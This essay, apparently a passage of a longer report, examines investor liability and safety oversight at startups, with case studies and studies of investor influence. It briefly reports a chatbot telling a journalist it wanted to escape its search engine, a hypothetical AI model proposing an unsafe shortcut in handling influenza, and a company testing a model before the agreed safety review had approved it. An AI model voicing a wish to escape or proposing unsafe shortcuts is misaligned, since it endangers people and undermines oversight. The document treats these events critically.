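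The passive investor is a small fund that accepted the lead's terms and reads the annual accounts. It has never asked about viruses. It didn't control the startup, touch the cabinet or know about the leak, so none of the three routes to liability applies. It loses the value of its shares and probably pays nothing more.

The second investor is a venture fund with a partner on the board. Six weeks before the accident, the startup's biosafety officer sent the partner a memo saying the cabinet had failed an airflow test and should be taken out of use. The partner read it and did not tell the other directors.

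The partner's greatest legal risk is a claim on the startup's behalf that she consciously ignored a warning. It is uncertain whether a court would call that bad faith. If she forgot about the memo during a busy month, she was probably only careless. The claim is much stronger if she believed the memo and stayed quiet to avoid frightening new investors.

The fund itself is better protected, because a court would presume that she acted as the startup's director. But if she had told the laboratory to keep using the cabinet until the fund had sold its shares, a court might treat the instruction as the fund's own act, because it would have hurt the startup and helped the fund.

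The victims could also accuse the fund of aiding and abetting. They would have to show that her knowledge counted as the fund's, that she knew the startup was doing wrong rather than merely running a risk, and that the fund gave substantial help. Silence would be weak evidence of help. A $3 million payment a week after the memo, meant to pay for more experiments in the same cabinet, would be better evidence. Even then, the fund would probably have a reasonable chance of winning.

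The third investor is a frontier AI developer. Two of its engineers work in the laboratory, and its model plans the experiments. The model proposed saving time by opening the cabinet before the air inside had cleared. The engineers approved the new procedure and programmed the robot to follow it.

This developer's engineers hold no position at the startup, so like Williams they were acting only for their employer. If they were negligent, the developer is normally liable as their employer. Limited liability is irrelevant because the developer would be just as liable if it owned no shares. Depending on the state, it might owe a share of the damages that reflects its fault, or the full $60 million.

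If the developer's engineers had not been on site and the startup's own scientists had followed the model's advice, the victims would have to rely on claims against the developer as a supplier. They might argue that the model was a defective component, as Garcia did, or that the developer knew it gave such dangerous advice. Both arguments are possible, but a court would probably also ask why trained scientists followed a model's advice to open a cabinet containing influenza.

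### Whether the law rewards investors who avoid looking

The passive fund is the least likely of the three to be held liable, although it was the only one that took no interest in the laboratory. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise investors to stay off the board, refuse inspection rights and ask the biosafety officer not to write to them.

That advice goes too far. *Bestfoods* protects ordinary monitoring, so an investor that inspects a laboratory once a year and sends its findings to the board has not taken over the laboratory. Knowledge alone does not make an investor liable for aiding and abetting; the investor must also give substantial help. The partner who received the memo could have forwarded it to the board, voted to shut the cabinet down, and asked the fund to hold back its next payment. Doing so would have left her in a much better legal position than keeping quiet did, and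 might have prevented the accident.

Checking a startup's safety practices carries one real legal risk for an investor. American courts can hold someone liable for a careless safety check if others relied on it or if it increased the danger. An investor that certifies a laboratory as safe after a quick tour could be worse off than one that never visited. An investor can reduce this risk by hiring a qualified inspector and making clear that the startup remains in charge of safety.

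Still, the requirement of actual knowledge gives investors some reason to stay ignorant. The claim against the bank in the Ponzi case was stronger partly because the bank had investigated. A bank that overlooked the same warning signs might have escaped liability. An investor that reasons this way would rather not receive accident reports, particularly if it is about to invest more.

Other areas of law treat deliberate ignorance more sensibly. Under the False Claims Act, a person "knows" that a claim is false if they deliberately avoid the truth or recklessly disregard it. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, that willful blindness counts as knowledge when someone believes a fact is very probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. If courts applied that rule to investors accused of aiding and abetting, a fund that heard rumours of a leak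 and cancelled its inspection could no longer plead ignorance.

The passive fund in the example would still escape liability because it never suspected anything. Holding it liable would require a law that obliged investors to ask about safety. Such a law could do harm if it made every small shareholder answerable for the laboratories they fund, since many would stop funding biology. It would be more reasonable to limit the duty to lead investors in companies that handle dangerous pathogens, since they can ask the most questions with the least effort.

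Congress could combine that duty with legal protection for investors who commission an independent inspection and give the results to the board. A lead investor would then face less legal risk from a bad report than from having no report. The protection should end if the investor learns that the danger is serious and keeps funding the same work.

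## Cases in which safety and speed conflicted

Courts have decided very little about what an investor should do when a startup moves faster than its safety checks. There is more public information about what funders have done, although much of it is unproven accusation, as in the JUUL and Character.AI suits. The cases are easier to compare if each is described by the same facts: what the funder held, what it knew, where the pressure for speed came from, what the funder did, and who was held responsible for the result.

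Only one of the main cases concerns biology. Red Queen Bio is not among them, since nobody has reported an accident there.

| Funder and company | What the funder held | Source of the pressure for speed | Who mainly had to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, OpenAI | Minority stake and a joint safety review | Apparently Microsoft, in the case of Bing | OpenAI |
| Two unnamed investors, Figure AI | Shares | Allegedly Figure's executives | Figure |
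| General Motors, Cruise | Large majority of the shares | Both companies | Cruise |
| National Institutes of Health, EcoHealth Alliance | Grants, no shares | None evident | EcoHealth, and to some extent NIH |
| Venture funds, Irregular | Shares | Unclear | Unclear |

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the test in India

Microsoft's early doubts about OpenAI were commercial. In 2017 Altman asked for computing power worth about $300 million at list prices, and Microsoft's executives discussed the request in emails that Musk's lawsuit later made public. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft. The Indian Express' *How Amazon may have pushed Microsoft into backing OpenAI years before ChatGPT* reports that the executives feared OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon" if they turned it down.

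Microsoft eventually invested heavily in OpenAI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 that the partnership always had commercial goals, including growth in cloud computing and new AI products. Another executive put Microsoft's revenue linked to OpenAI at nearly $9.5 billion by March 2025, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*. Microsoft was an investor, a supplier of computing power and a customer for the models, and as a customer it could gain a lot from releasing a product early.

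It also had an unusually formal safety arrangement. In 2021 the two companies set up procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft described in an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a further product. Their staff would document the model's risks and the steps taken to address them, using adversarial testing and sometimes outside evaluators. Microsoft would separately review the finished product, because a model can behave differently once it is part of a search engine.

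Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, according to a *New York Times* report that the NZ Herald republished in June 2024. Some OpenAI employees believed the test included GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said Microsoft had skipped the safety board's review. He said he was told that the board hadn't approved the test and had learned of it from reports that Bing was behaving strangely. By his account, the board then did nothing to stop a wider release.

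Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, first denied this and said that the Indian tests hadn't used any OpenAI model. In an August 2024 letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote that Microsoft had reversed its denial after the press looked into it, and referred to the company's "admission" that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in India before safety approval (Warren and Trahan 2024). They cite the *New York Times* for the reversal, so their letter is not independent confirmation, but Microsoft's original denial no longer seems tenable.

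Fortune (2023) reported that Indian users seemed to have encountered the chatbot's odd behaviour months before its public launch. However, Microsoft had been testing chat features in India with earlier models since late 2020, according to a company statement in Semafor, so some of those complaints may concern older software that the joint board had no reason to review. Kokotajlo's claim that the board learned of the test and let the release continue is second-hand.

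#### The release of Bing in 2023

Microsoft received a second warning before the public launch in February 2023. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against putting its early model into Bing because the model might give inaccurate or bizarre answers. Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway, and within weeks it had told a journalist that it loved him and wanted to escape from the search engine.

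Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, hurried the launch of its own product and needed only OpenAI's model to do it. OpenAI gave a warning but apparently didn't prevent the launch. People who worry about investors usually imagine either a greedy backer hurrying a careful founder or a cautious backer with a reckless founder. This case is closer to the first, except that the product belonged to the backer.

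The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* recounts Microsoft's argument for releasing its chatbot early. Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, said at the time that nobody could build a perfect product in a laboratory and that the company had to test it with people. According to Microsoft's update for the summit, specialists had tried to make the chatbot misbehave in several rounds of testing before a limited preview. Microsoft also limited the length of conversations because long ones tended to drift.

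Releasing a product and fixing its faults as they appear is defensible for a chatbot whose mistakes are mostly embarrassing, because the company can correct them quickly. The same approach would be dangerous in a laboratory that grows influenza, where a fault could expose people to the virus. An investor used to funding software may therefore need to change some of its habits before it funds biology.

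The joint board's weakness seems to have been enforcement. Two companies had agreed on a review, but one could start a test without waiting for it, and no penalty is known to have followed. A startup and its lead investor could easily repeat this mistake by creating a safety committee without specifying who may stop an experiment or what happens if someone starts one without asking.

Warren and Trahan asked who could veto a release, when someone could overrule that person, and how often OpenAI's products had bypassed safety procedures. They put these questions to OpenAI, although Microsoft had run the test. The Adams case involves a different accusation, that Microsoft made poor use of its power to approve a release.

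Warren and Trahan also thought Altman's private investments might encourage haste. He had invested more than $1 million in RainAI, a chip startup, and OpenAI later signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of its chips. The link is plausible because a company that releases more products needs more chips, but these facts don't show that Altman hurried a release for this reason. They suggest that a check for conflicts of interest, like the one OpenAI made before investing in Red Queen Bio, should cover whether someone's holdings could affect safety decisions as well as the deal's price.

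### Microsoft and the removal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned to the job five days later. The evidence is mixed on whether this was a fight between safety and investors' money, as many people describe it.

Warren and Trahan cite a report that when OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, they were partly worried about selling new technology before they understood its consequences. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. But Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, denied that a disagreement about safety was the reason for the removal. The directors may have acted because they had lost trust in Altman, partly but not mainly over safety.

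Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and received little notice of the decision to remove Altman. Nadella testified that he repeatedly asked the directors what had happened and got no meaningful explanation, which he called "amateur city". He denied pressing them to take Altman back and said Microsoft wanted stability. Nover's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* says instead that Microsoft, as lead investor, pressed for Altman's return.

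Both sides agree that Microsoft offered Altman and several colleagues a new research team of their own, which was its most powerful act. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave if the board did not resign. Even if Nadella never asked the directors to reinstate anyone, his offer meant that they could lose the staff, and much of the company's value, if they kept to their decision. Employees also had money at stake, because Altman's removal threatened a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

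Three of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman left the board. Microsoft then received an observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024. Although the episode is poor evidence that Microsoft wanted less safety, it is strong evidence that an investor can defeat a board that has a legal right to slow a company down, by offering jobs to the people the company needs. A biology startup with an independent safety director would face the same danger if its lead investor could hire the startup's scientists.

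### Figure AI and the safety plan shown to investors

Figure AI builds general-purpose humanoid robots. In November 2025 its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued it in a federal court in northern California, claiming that it dismissed him days after he complained about safety. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he says the company had rejected several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

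Gruendel warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. The Rundown reports that he also described a malfunction in which a robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Nobody seems to have been seriously hurt, so the dispute is about how Figure responded to his warnings.

Executives asked Gruendel to present a safety plan to two potential investors, both of whom later invested. He warned his superiors not to weaken it afterwards. dev.ua, quoting court documents, reports his claim that the plan changed dramatically in the month the funding round closed, and that this "could be interpreted as fraud".

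If he is right, the two investors looked at a safety plan before deciding whether to invest, which many funds never do. They may also have been deceived, in which case their due diligence failed because it ended once they had invested. The accounts of the suit don't name them, so it would be wrong to assume that either was Parkway Venture Capital, which led the round that valued Figure at $39 billion in September 2025. OODA Loop notes that the valuation had risen fifteenfold since early 2024, when Jeff Bezos, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the investors.

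Kalil adds in *'Skull-Cracking Force'*, a blog post that paraphrases the complaint, that Figure's leaders blocked some precautions because these would have made the robot look less impressive to investors. That would be a subtler form of pressure, since founders who expect a large investment for a striking demonstration can work out what might spoil it without investors asking anyone to hurry.

Figure denies the allegations and says it will fight them in court. A spokesperson said the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, whereas he says the company cited a vague change in business direction. A young company may also have good reasons to rewrite a safety plan, such as a redesign of the robot. The press accounts date from the days after he sued, and it is unclear how far the case had progressed by December 2026.

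An investor could guard against what Gruendel describes without deciding who is telling the truth. It could attach the safety plan to the investment contract and require the founders to report any substantial change before it takes effect. It could also ask to meet the head of safety without the founders a few months after closing. If that person had recently left, the investor would know to ask why.

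### General Motors and Cruise

General Motors (GM) bought Cruise, a developer of self-driving cars, in 2016 and later brought in outside investors such as Honda. In 2023 GM still owned most of Cruise, and GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, sat on Cruise's board. As the controlling owner, GM had far more power than a lead investor that holds 12.5% of a startup.

On October 2, 2023, a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

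Cruise made things worse by not telling regulators plainly about the dragging. California suspended its permits for driverless cars on October 24, and two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, among other failings.

Both companies pushed for speed. Cruise was expanding into new cities, and GM had told its shareholders that the business might bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. In August 2023, California asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after a collision with a fire engine. GM's directors could have learned from news reports that the authorities were uneasy, but that doesn't mean anyone at GM knew about the specific fault behind the dragging.

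GM used its power quickly after the crash. Cruise's founder and chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and GM's head of legal affairs became one of two executives running Cruise. Cruise dismissed nine other leaders in December. GM planned to cut its spending on Cruise by about $1 billion in 2024. The cars returned to some roads that year with people behind the wheel, but in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

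GM is an example of a funder that halted a dangerous operation, but it did so only after the state had suspended the permits. GM attributed its final decision to the time and money the business needed and to growing competition. By then it had spent more than $10 billion. An owner that had lost less might have carried on, and one that was making a profit from the business might have been more willing to tolerate the safety problems.

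Cruise bore most of the formal consequences. It paid a $1.5 million penalty to the federal road-safety regulator and another $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report about the crash. GM lost a great deal of money, which gave it a strong incentive to care about safety, but no court or regulator punished it as an investor.

Halting a laboratory would be harder than parking cars because stored pathogens still need looking after. A biology investor that wants to stop the work therefore has to keep paying for some of it.

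### EcoHealth Alliance and its government funders

EcoHealth Alliance was an American non-profit that studied diseases that spread from animals to people. It received grants from NIH and gave part of the money to other laboratories, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Because NIH held no shares in EcoHealth, its power came from the conditions of the grant.

Some of the work combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. One condition required EcoHealth to stop these experiments and notify NIH if a combined virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with one such virus became sicker than expected. EcoHealth disagreed and said it had included the result in a 2018 report.

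In January 2023, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services published an audit of the relationship between NIH and EcoHealth. It covered three grants worth about $8 million, of which EcoHealth had passed about $1.8 million to eight other organizations. The auditors found that NIH had recognized possible risks but had not monitored the work effectively or acted in time. EcoHealth had submitted one progress report nearly two years late, and NIH had been slow to follow up.

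The auditors also criticized NIH for improperly ending a grant in April 2020, when the pandemic had made the Wuhan laboratory a political issue. NIH had been too slow to ask for a missing report, and then it withdrew money too hastily. A funder that neglects routine checks may have few options except drastic measures when the public becomes alarmed.

In May 2024 the department suspended EcoHealth from federal funding, and in January 2025 it barred the organization for five years. Its reasons included the late report and EcoHealth's failure to provide laboratory records from Wuhan. The audit did not try to determine where COVID-19 came from, and none of this established its origin.

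Pressure for speed is hard to find in this case, since EcoHealth had no product to bring to market. The funder did not pay enough attention, which suggests that funders without a profit motive can still monitor badly. This matters for proposals to replace investors with public funders or to make investors behave more like them.

Sengupta and Samani argue in ImpactAlpha that the problem was less the support for risky research than weak transparency and governance, and that the public judges funders by the oversight they require. EcoHealth is a good example because it was itself a funder of the Wuhan laboratory. It lost its income largely because it couldn't show what was happening in a laboratory that another organization ran.

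NIH had a contract with EcoHealth, and EcoHealth had one with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but NIH still didn't receive the laboratory notebooks. A startup that sends live-virus tests to an outside laboratory is in a position much like EcoHealth's, and its lead investor is one step further from the laboratory, as NIH was. Inspection rights therefore need to be tested early. An investor could ask for a small set of records in the first few months, while the relationship is friendly and there is still money to pay.

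### Irregular

Irregular is a young company that tests the security of AI models, partly by checking whether they can break into computer systems. In September 2025, it announced an $80 million investment led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. In 2026, it was linked to incidents at Meta and Google. It is unclear how much of the fault was Irregular's, or whether anyone has asked its investors to account for the incidents.

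Irregular sells safety testing, but that work involves the same abilities that worry people, and its customers want results before a planned release. Those customers could rush the company even if its investors were patient. An investor might also be less cautious about a startup that exists to find dangers, as some of Red Queen Bio's defenders were.

A lead investor could reasonably ask such a company how it keeps its tests away from real systems, and who must tell the customer if a test gets out. These questions are similar to those a biology investor would ask about containment, and most partners in a technology fund should be able to understand the answers.

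### Investors that demanded safety work before any harm

There are few clear examples of investors slowing a startup down before anything went wrong. Sengupta and Samani say that some investors have begun to ask about containment, but don't name any. They also claim that AI and climate companies that adopted safety measures early found better partners and fewer regulatory obstacles, but this is less useful as evidence because they don't name the companies.

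Atomico and Juniper say they refuse some deals, which makes them partial examples of a conflict between safety and speed. Refusing a deal keeps the investor from being responsible for a bad project, but it protects the public only if the founders change their plans or cannot find the money elsewhere. Neither firm's statement shows whether either happened.

Microsoft is one of the better examples of an investor taking responsibility for safety, despite its later conduct. It helped create a joint safety review with OpenAI in 2021, before any law required one and well before ChatGPT drew wide attention to the subject. According to Microsoft, the review did examine GPT-4. An investor can evidently help build a safety check and go around it the next year, so a fund's written policy is a limited guide to how it will behave when a competitor is close behind.

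The two investors in Figure may also have belonged in this group. Their questions would probably have stayed private if the company had kept the plan they saw and nobody had sued.

### Why successes rarely become public

Accidents injure people and lead to official reports and sometimes a trial, so they are better documented than cases in which a careful investor may have prevented one. If a lead investor finds a fault and the startup replaces an air filter, for example, the founders have no reason to announce it, and the investor has promised to keep their affairs confidential. Even the people involved may never know whether the old filter would have failed.

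Reasoning from famous cases can mislead. In a hypothetical group of 200 startups that all handle dangerous organisms, half have lead investors who insist on safety checks, and 2% of those startups have a serious accident within ten years. The other half have lead investors who never ask for checks, and 6% of those startups have a serious accident in the same period. Newspapers would report eight accidents, two of them at companies whose investors had been careful.

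In this invented example, the checks cut the risk by two-thirds, but a reader might conclude from those two companies that the checks were useless. To see the benefit, the reader would also need to know about the 98 careful companies where nothing happened. No list of such companies exists for biology startups, and the few real cases above can't replace one.

The real cases are also unusual because they involve famous companies and very large sums. Much of the information about them comes from former employees, politicians and opposing lawyers, who each had a reason to speak, while confidential settlements and quiet resignations are missing. So readers can't infer from these cases how often investors hurry startups, or whether venture funds behave worse than corporate investors.

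These cases are better evidence of how particular safeguards fail. One company can go ahead without a joint review, and founders can be accused of changing a plan once they have the money. A majority owner with a board seat can fail to act until a regulator does. A grant-maker can set a good reporting condition and then not follow up when a report is missing. Each of these happened, or allegedly happened, to an organization with more money and staff than most lead investors have.

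The pattern in who was called to account is more tentative. Officials and courts mostly pursued the company that ran the operation, as people who hold the operator responsible would want. But in the Indian test the investor ran the operation, and Congress still wrote to the startup. If that is typical, investors may escape questions even about their own conduct because the companies they fund are better known.

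Funders could reveal some of the unreported successes without embarrassing anyone. If signatories of the Bio Funders Compact share records of the proposals they reject, they could also include what they asked a startup to change and whether it did, without naming the company.

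## What studies show about investors, speed and safety

Famous cases can't show whether investors usually hurry a startup or make it more careful, because they leave out the companies where nothing went wrong. Statistical studies can include those companies, but studies of venture capital tend to measure commercial results. Some of the clearest evidence of harm to people comes from healthcare, where private equity firms have bought whole hospitals and nursing homes.

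### Time to market

In *The Interaction between Product Market and Financing Strategy*, Hellmann and Puri (2000) used hand-collected data on high-tech startups in Silicon Valley and found that those with venture capital took significantly less time to bring a product to market. The difference was especially large for innovators, as opposed to imitators, and innovators were also more likely to get venture capital. A startup with a new way of engineering cells would presumably count as an innovator.

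This finding doesn't establish that the money caused the speed. Venture funds may choose startups that are already close to a launch, and researchers can't observe everything a fund sees when it chooses.

A faster launch is also not necessarily careless. A startup might launch early because it could afford three more technicians and a second safety cabinet, or because it skipped a test, and the launch date would be the same in both cases.

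### New airline routes as an experiment

*The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, by Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, avoids the selection problem by studying companies that investors had already chosen. It uses new airline routes, which made some companies easier for their investors to visit for reasons unrelated to how well the companies were doing.

Flagship Ventures, a fund in Cambridge, Massachusetts, backed Anesta, a biopharmaceutical company in Salt Lake City. Until Delta introduced a direct flight in 1988, the fastest route from Boston included a stop in Chicago. If Anesta's patents increased after 1988 by more than those of companies whose investors had gained no new route, the easier journey is a likely explanation. The researchers also allowed for changes in each city, in case all of Salt Lake City's companies were doing well that year.

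The study covered 22,986 American companies and 3,158 lead investors between 1977 and 2006. New airline routes shortened the round trip between investor and company by an average of 126 minutes for 1,131 pairs. Afterwards, the companies produced 3.1% more patents, and other inventors cited each patent 5.8% more often. The chance that a company went public in a given year rose by about one percentage point. Most of these effects appeared one to two years after the route opened and none appeared before it, so the airlines were probably not responding to the companies' success.

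The effect came mainly from lead investors. When a new route helped one of the smaller investors in a round, it made much less difference.

Bernstein and colleagues couldn't observe investors' visits to companies, so they surveyed 306 venture capitalists. Of these, 86% agreed that direct flights increase the time investors spend at companies. Respondents visited each of their companies about ten times a year on average, with a median of six. Only 14.5% of the people contacted replied, and large firms were overrepresented, so other investors may visit less often.

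Saving two hours on a journey is a small change, yet it measurably affected what the companies produced. That supports the claim that lead investors influence a startup after the deal closes, and that they can fairly be held to a higher standard than investors who only follow. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because the study measured patents and public offerings, which investors hope to profit from. On an extra visit, a partner might notice an expired filter or might ask for an earlier demonstration. The study recorded neither accidents nor precautions, so it can't show whether the visits made the companies safer.

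The survey shows that a basic safety check need not take much time. An investor who already visits a laboratory six times a year could spend an hour of one visit on containment.

### What founders of AI startups said about investors

Winecoff and Watkins's interviews with 23 entrepreneurs offer some evidence of what investors ask for. The entrepreneurs came from 20 startups, seven of them in healthcare, that had raised less than $50 million or were still in their early funding rounds. The interviews, published in 2022 shortly before the release of ChatGPT, describe an earlier market for AI companies.

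One entrepreneur thought that venture funds relied on their experience with ordinary software to judge AI companies, though ordinary software usually needs less specialist work, data labelling and continuous checking. These funds might set deadlines and targets that undermined sound methods. Another entrepreneur recalled investors at a previous startup who wanted publicity to raise the next round at a higher price, when the business needed to grow slowly.

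Careful work could also look worse to outsiders. One founder trained his model on varied data so that it would work in realistic conditions. His company lost credibility when competitors who used more uniform data reported higher accuracy. A biology startup could lose credibility in the same way if it spent two months testing its containment while a rival announced results.

The entrepreneurs had some room to resist. One ended early talks with an investor who wanted a different exit from the one she planned. Another looked for investors who would accept losing some sales to uphold the company's values. Several avoided venture capitalists because they expected their goals to conflict, and some of them relied on customers' payments or crowdfunding instead. Founders had the most freedom when money was plentiful, and one said that investors in AI "find you".

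Some investors may be less cautious during periods of hype. One entrepreneur blamed the enthusiasm for AI on investors' fear of missing a lucrative deal. Tomei and colleagues argue that biases during these periods can lead companies to underestimate their own dislike of uncertainty and so take on more risk than they want.

Entrepreneurs felt pressure from regulation as well as from investors. Most of those who discussed approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, found it expensive or legally burdensome. Some tried to operate in grey areas or use loopholes. The entrepreneurs generally welcomed privacy rules, which matched their own values. A founder with no investors might therefore still avoid a costly safety rule, particularly one that seemed arbitrary.

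These interviews show how pressure can arise, but not how often it does. Winecoff and Watkins found participants through online groups, direct messages and personal contacts, and heard only the founders' side.

### Deaths in nursing homes

Private equity firms, like venture funds, invest other people's money, but they usually buy whole established companies, often with large loans, and aim to sell them at a profit. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examined what happened after such firms bought American nursing homes. The study covered about 12,400 for-profit homes from 2000 to 2017, of which private equity firms acquired 1,674, and 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people.

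In a simple comparison, the share of patients who died during their stay or within the next 90 days rose by only 0.3 percentage points after a buyout, about 2% of the usual rate. But the homes had also begun to admit healthier patients, which could hide a decline in care.

To correct for this, the researchers relied on patients' tendency to choose a home near where they live (the median distance was 4.8 miles). Whether a patient's nearest home belongs to a private equity firm is partly due to chance, so it can stand in for random assignment. With this method, they found that going to a private equity home raised short-term mortality by 11%. The figures imply that roughly 15% of patients would have died anyway, so the increase is one or two extra deaths per hundred patients.

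An earlier draft, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, put the increase at 10% and the total at 20,150 deaths over twelve years. The revised working paper and the journal article by Gupta and colleagues (2024) both give 11%.

Staffing may explain part of the effect. Frontline nursing assistants, who help patients move and keep the home clean, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after a buyout. The homes also hired more registered nurses, who handle more of the medical care, and care for the sickest patients seems to have been as good as before. The extra deaths were mostly among lower-risk patients, who may have depended more on the assistants. The homes' interest payments also more than tripled.

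Gupta and colleagues caution that they could only partly correct for how private equity firms choose which nursing homes to buy. Some patients did slightly better after a buyout. Gupta and colleagues also cite other research in which private equity owners increased nurse staffing where homes faced strong competition and reduced it elsewhere.

A separate study, *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes*, looked at long-stay residents between 2012 and 2018 and counted their emergency visits and hospital stays for conditions that good routine care can often control. Before adjustment for differences between the homes, the visits rose by 13.1% and the stays by 10.4% in homes with private equity investment, relative to other for-profit homes.

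### Infections in hospitals and visits to clinics

Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) compared 662,095 stays at 51 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with about 4.2 million stays at 259 similar hospitals. The buyouts were associated with a 25.4% increase in conditions that patients acquired in hospital, mainly falls and bloodstream infections from tubes placed in large veins. Surgical infections doubled from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000 stays even though the hospitals performed 8.1% fewer operations, according to Medical Xpress (2023).

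However, slightly fewer patients died in the private equity hospitals than the comparison would predict, and by 30 days after discharge there was no difference. Medical Economics' *What happens to patient care after private equity acquires a hospital* reports the researchers' explanation that these hospitals were more likely to transfer patients elsewhere. A death after a transfer doesn't raise the first hospital's death rate. The researchers also suggest that staff cuts may have caused the extra falls and infections.

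Results were better in primary care. Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026), in *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, found no clinically meaningful change in hospital stays after private equity firms bought primary care practices, and a modest fall in emergency visits. The mix of patients did not change, so a shift toward healthier patients probably doesn't explain the result.

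The type of harm may account for some of the disagreement. A nursing assistant with less time for each patient may fail to prevent a fall that same afternoon, whereas a hospital stay depends on many things besides the family doctor. How easily customers can judge the service probably matters too. Nursing-home patients may be confused or very ill, and Gupta and colleagues found the largest effect among those who went to a private equity home mainly because it was close.

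By that standard, laboratory safety is a worrying case. The people an exhaust filter protects can't see it, and most aren't the startup's customers. A drug company that buys the startup's vaccine will examine the vaccine much more closely than the lab's ventilation.

### Differences between a buyout and a seed round

A private equity firm that owns a nursing home can order it to employ fewer assistants, whereas an investor with 13% of a startup can only press the founders to employ fewer biosafety officers. The healthcare results are therefore better evidence of what owners do with control than of what minority investors achieve by persuasion. They are more relevant to an AI developer that buys a biology company outright, as Anthropic did with Coefficient Bio.

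A buyout also often leaves a company with large debts, and the interest payments leave less money for wages and maintenance, whereas a seed round adds cash. A startup that has just received $4 million can afford a new filter more easily than it could the week before. It is probably most tempted to delay a replacement when that money runs low.

Rates of falls and infections are also a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. A laboratory could reduce needle injuries by buying better gloves while worn seals on its virus cabinet made an outbreak more likely. The opposite could happen if a company focused so much on containment that it neglected wet floors.

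### How many companies a study of accidents would need

Suppose that startups handling dangerous organisms have one serious accident for every 1,000 company-years, where a company-year is one company operating for one year. Suppose also that safety checks by investors halve that rate. Researchers compare two equal groups of startups, one with checks and one without. They want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the checks actually do nothing. The number of company-years they need in each group is about:

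n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 + 0.0005) ÷ (0.001 − 0.0005)² ≈ 47,000

The value 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and 0.84 from the desired chance of detection. The two groups together need about 94,000 company-years. The researchers would expect about 47 accidents in the group without checks and 24 in the group with them.

That is far more data than anyone is likely to have. A group of 200 startups would take 470 years to provide it. Even if all 22,986 companies in Bernstein and colleagues' dataset, which covers three decades of American venture capital, handled dangerous organisms, each would have to supply about four years of accident records.

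A smaller study could easily mislead. If safety checks halved the risk of an accident and researchers followed 200 startups for ten years, they would expect one accident among the 100 unchecked startups and 0.5 among the 100 checked ones. They would have a 22% chance of seeing no accidents at all. The chance that the checked startups would have at least as many accidents as the unchecked ones is 53%.

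Studying an event this rare requires a large sample. Before the buyouts, surgical infections occurred in roughly one of every 900 hospital stays, close to the accident rate in the example. Kannan and colleagues could examine them because they had data on millions of stays.

The researchers need about 71 events in total to detect a halving of the event rate, whatever the initial rate, so they need more companies when events are rarer. The rates below are invented.

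| Event | Yearly rate without checks | Company-years needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 1 per company | 47 |
| Minor spill or exposure | 1 in 10 companies | 470 |
| Serious accident | 1 in 1,000 companies | 47,000 |
| Catastrophic release | 1 in 100,000 companies | 4.7 million |

The calculation assumes that accidents at different startups are independent and that the groups are otherwise alike. Real groups would differ, because careful investors probably choose careful founders. Researchers would then have the same problem as Hellmann and Puri, who could not separate the effect of venture capital from how funds choose companies.

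The benefit of safety checks can be large even if no study could detect it. If a serious accident would do $10 billion of harm, checks that halve a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 would save society an average of $5 million per company each year. An annual inspection would cost far less. Nobody can supply statistical proof that inspections work, so investors deciding whether to pay for one have to rely on what engineers know about how containment fails.

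### Measuring precautions instead of accidents

Near misses are common enough to study, but counts of them can be misleading. A lead investor that requires founders to report every near miss within two days will probably receive more reports than one that never asks, and its startups might look more dangerous because they reported more honestly.

Researchers could avoid this by sending inspectors to check the precautions directly. If 30% of startups had an overdue exhaust filter and a yearly audit by the lead investor cut that share to 15%, a study would need only about 118 startups in each group for the same 80% chance of detecting the change. The venture capitalists in the airline survey had between six and seven companies each, so about 36 such investors could supply enough startups if all the companies had laboratories.

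The investors could audit a randomly chosen half of the startups in the first year and the rest in the second. Random selection would make careful founders about equally common in both halves. At the end of the first year, inspectors who didn't know which startups had been audited could visit all of them.

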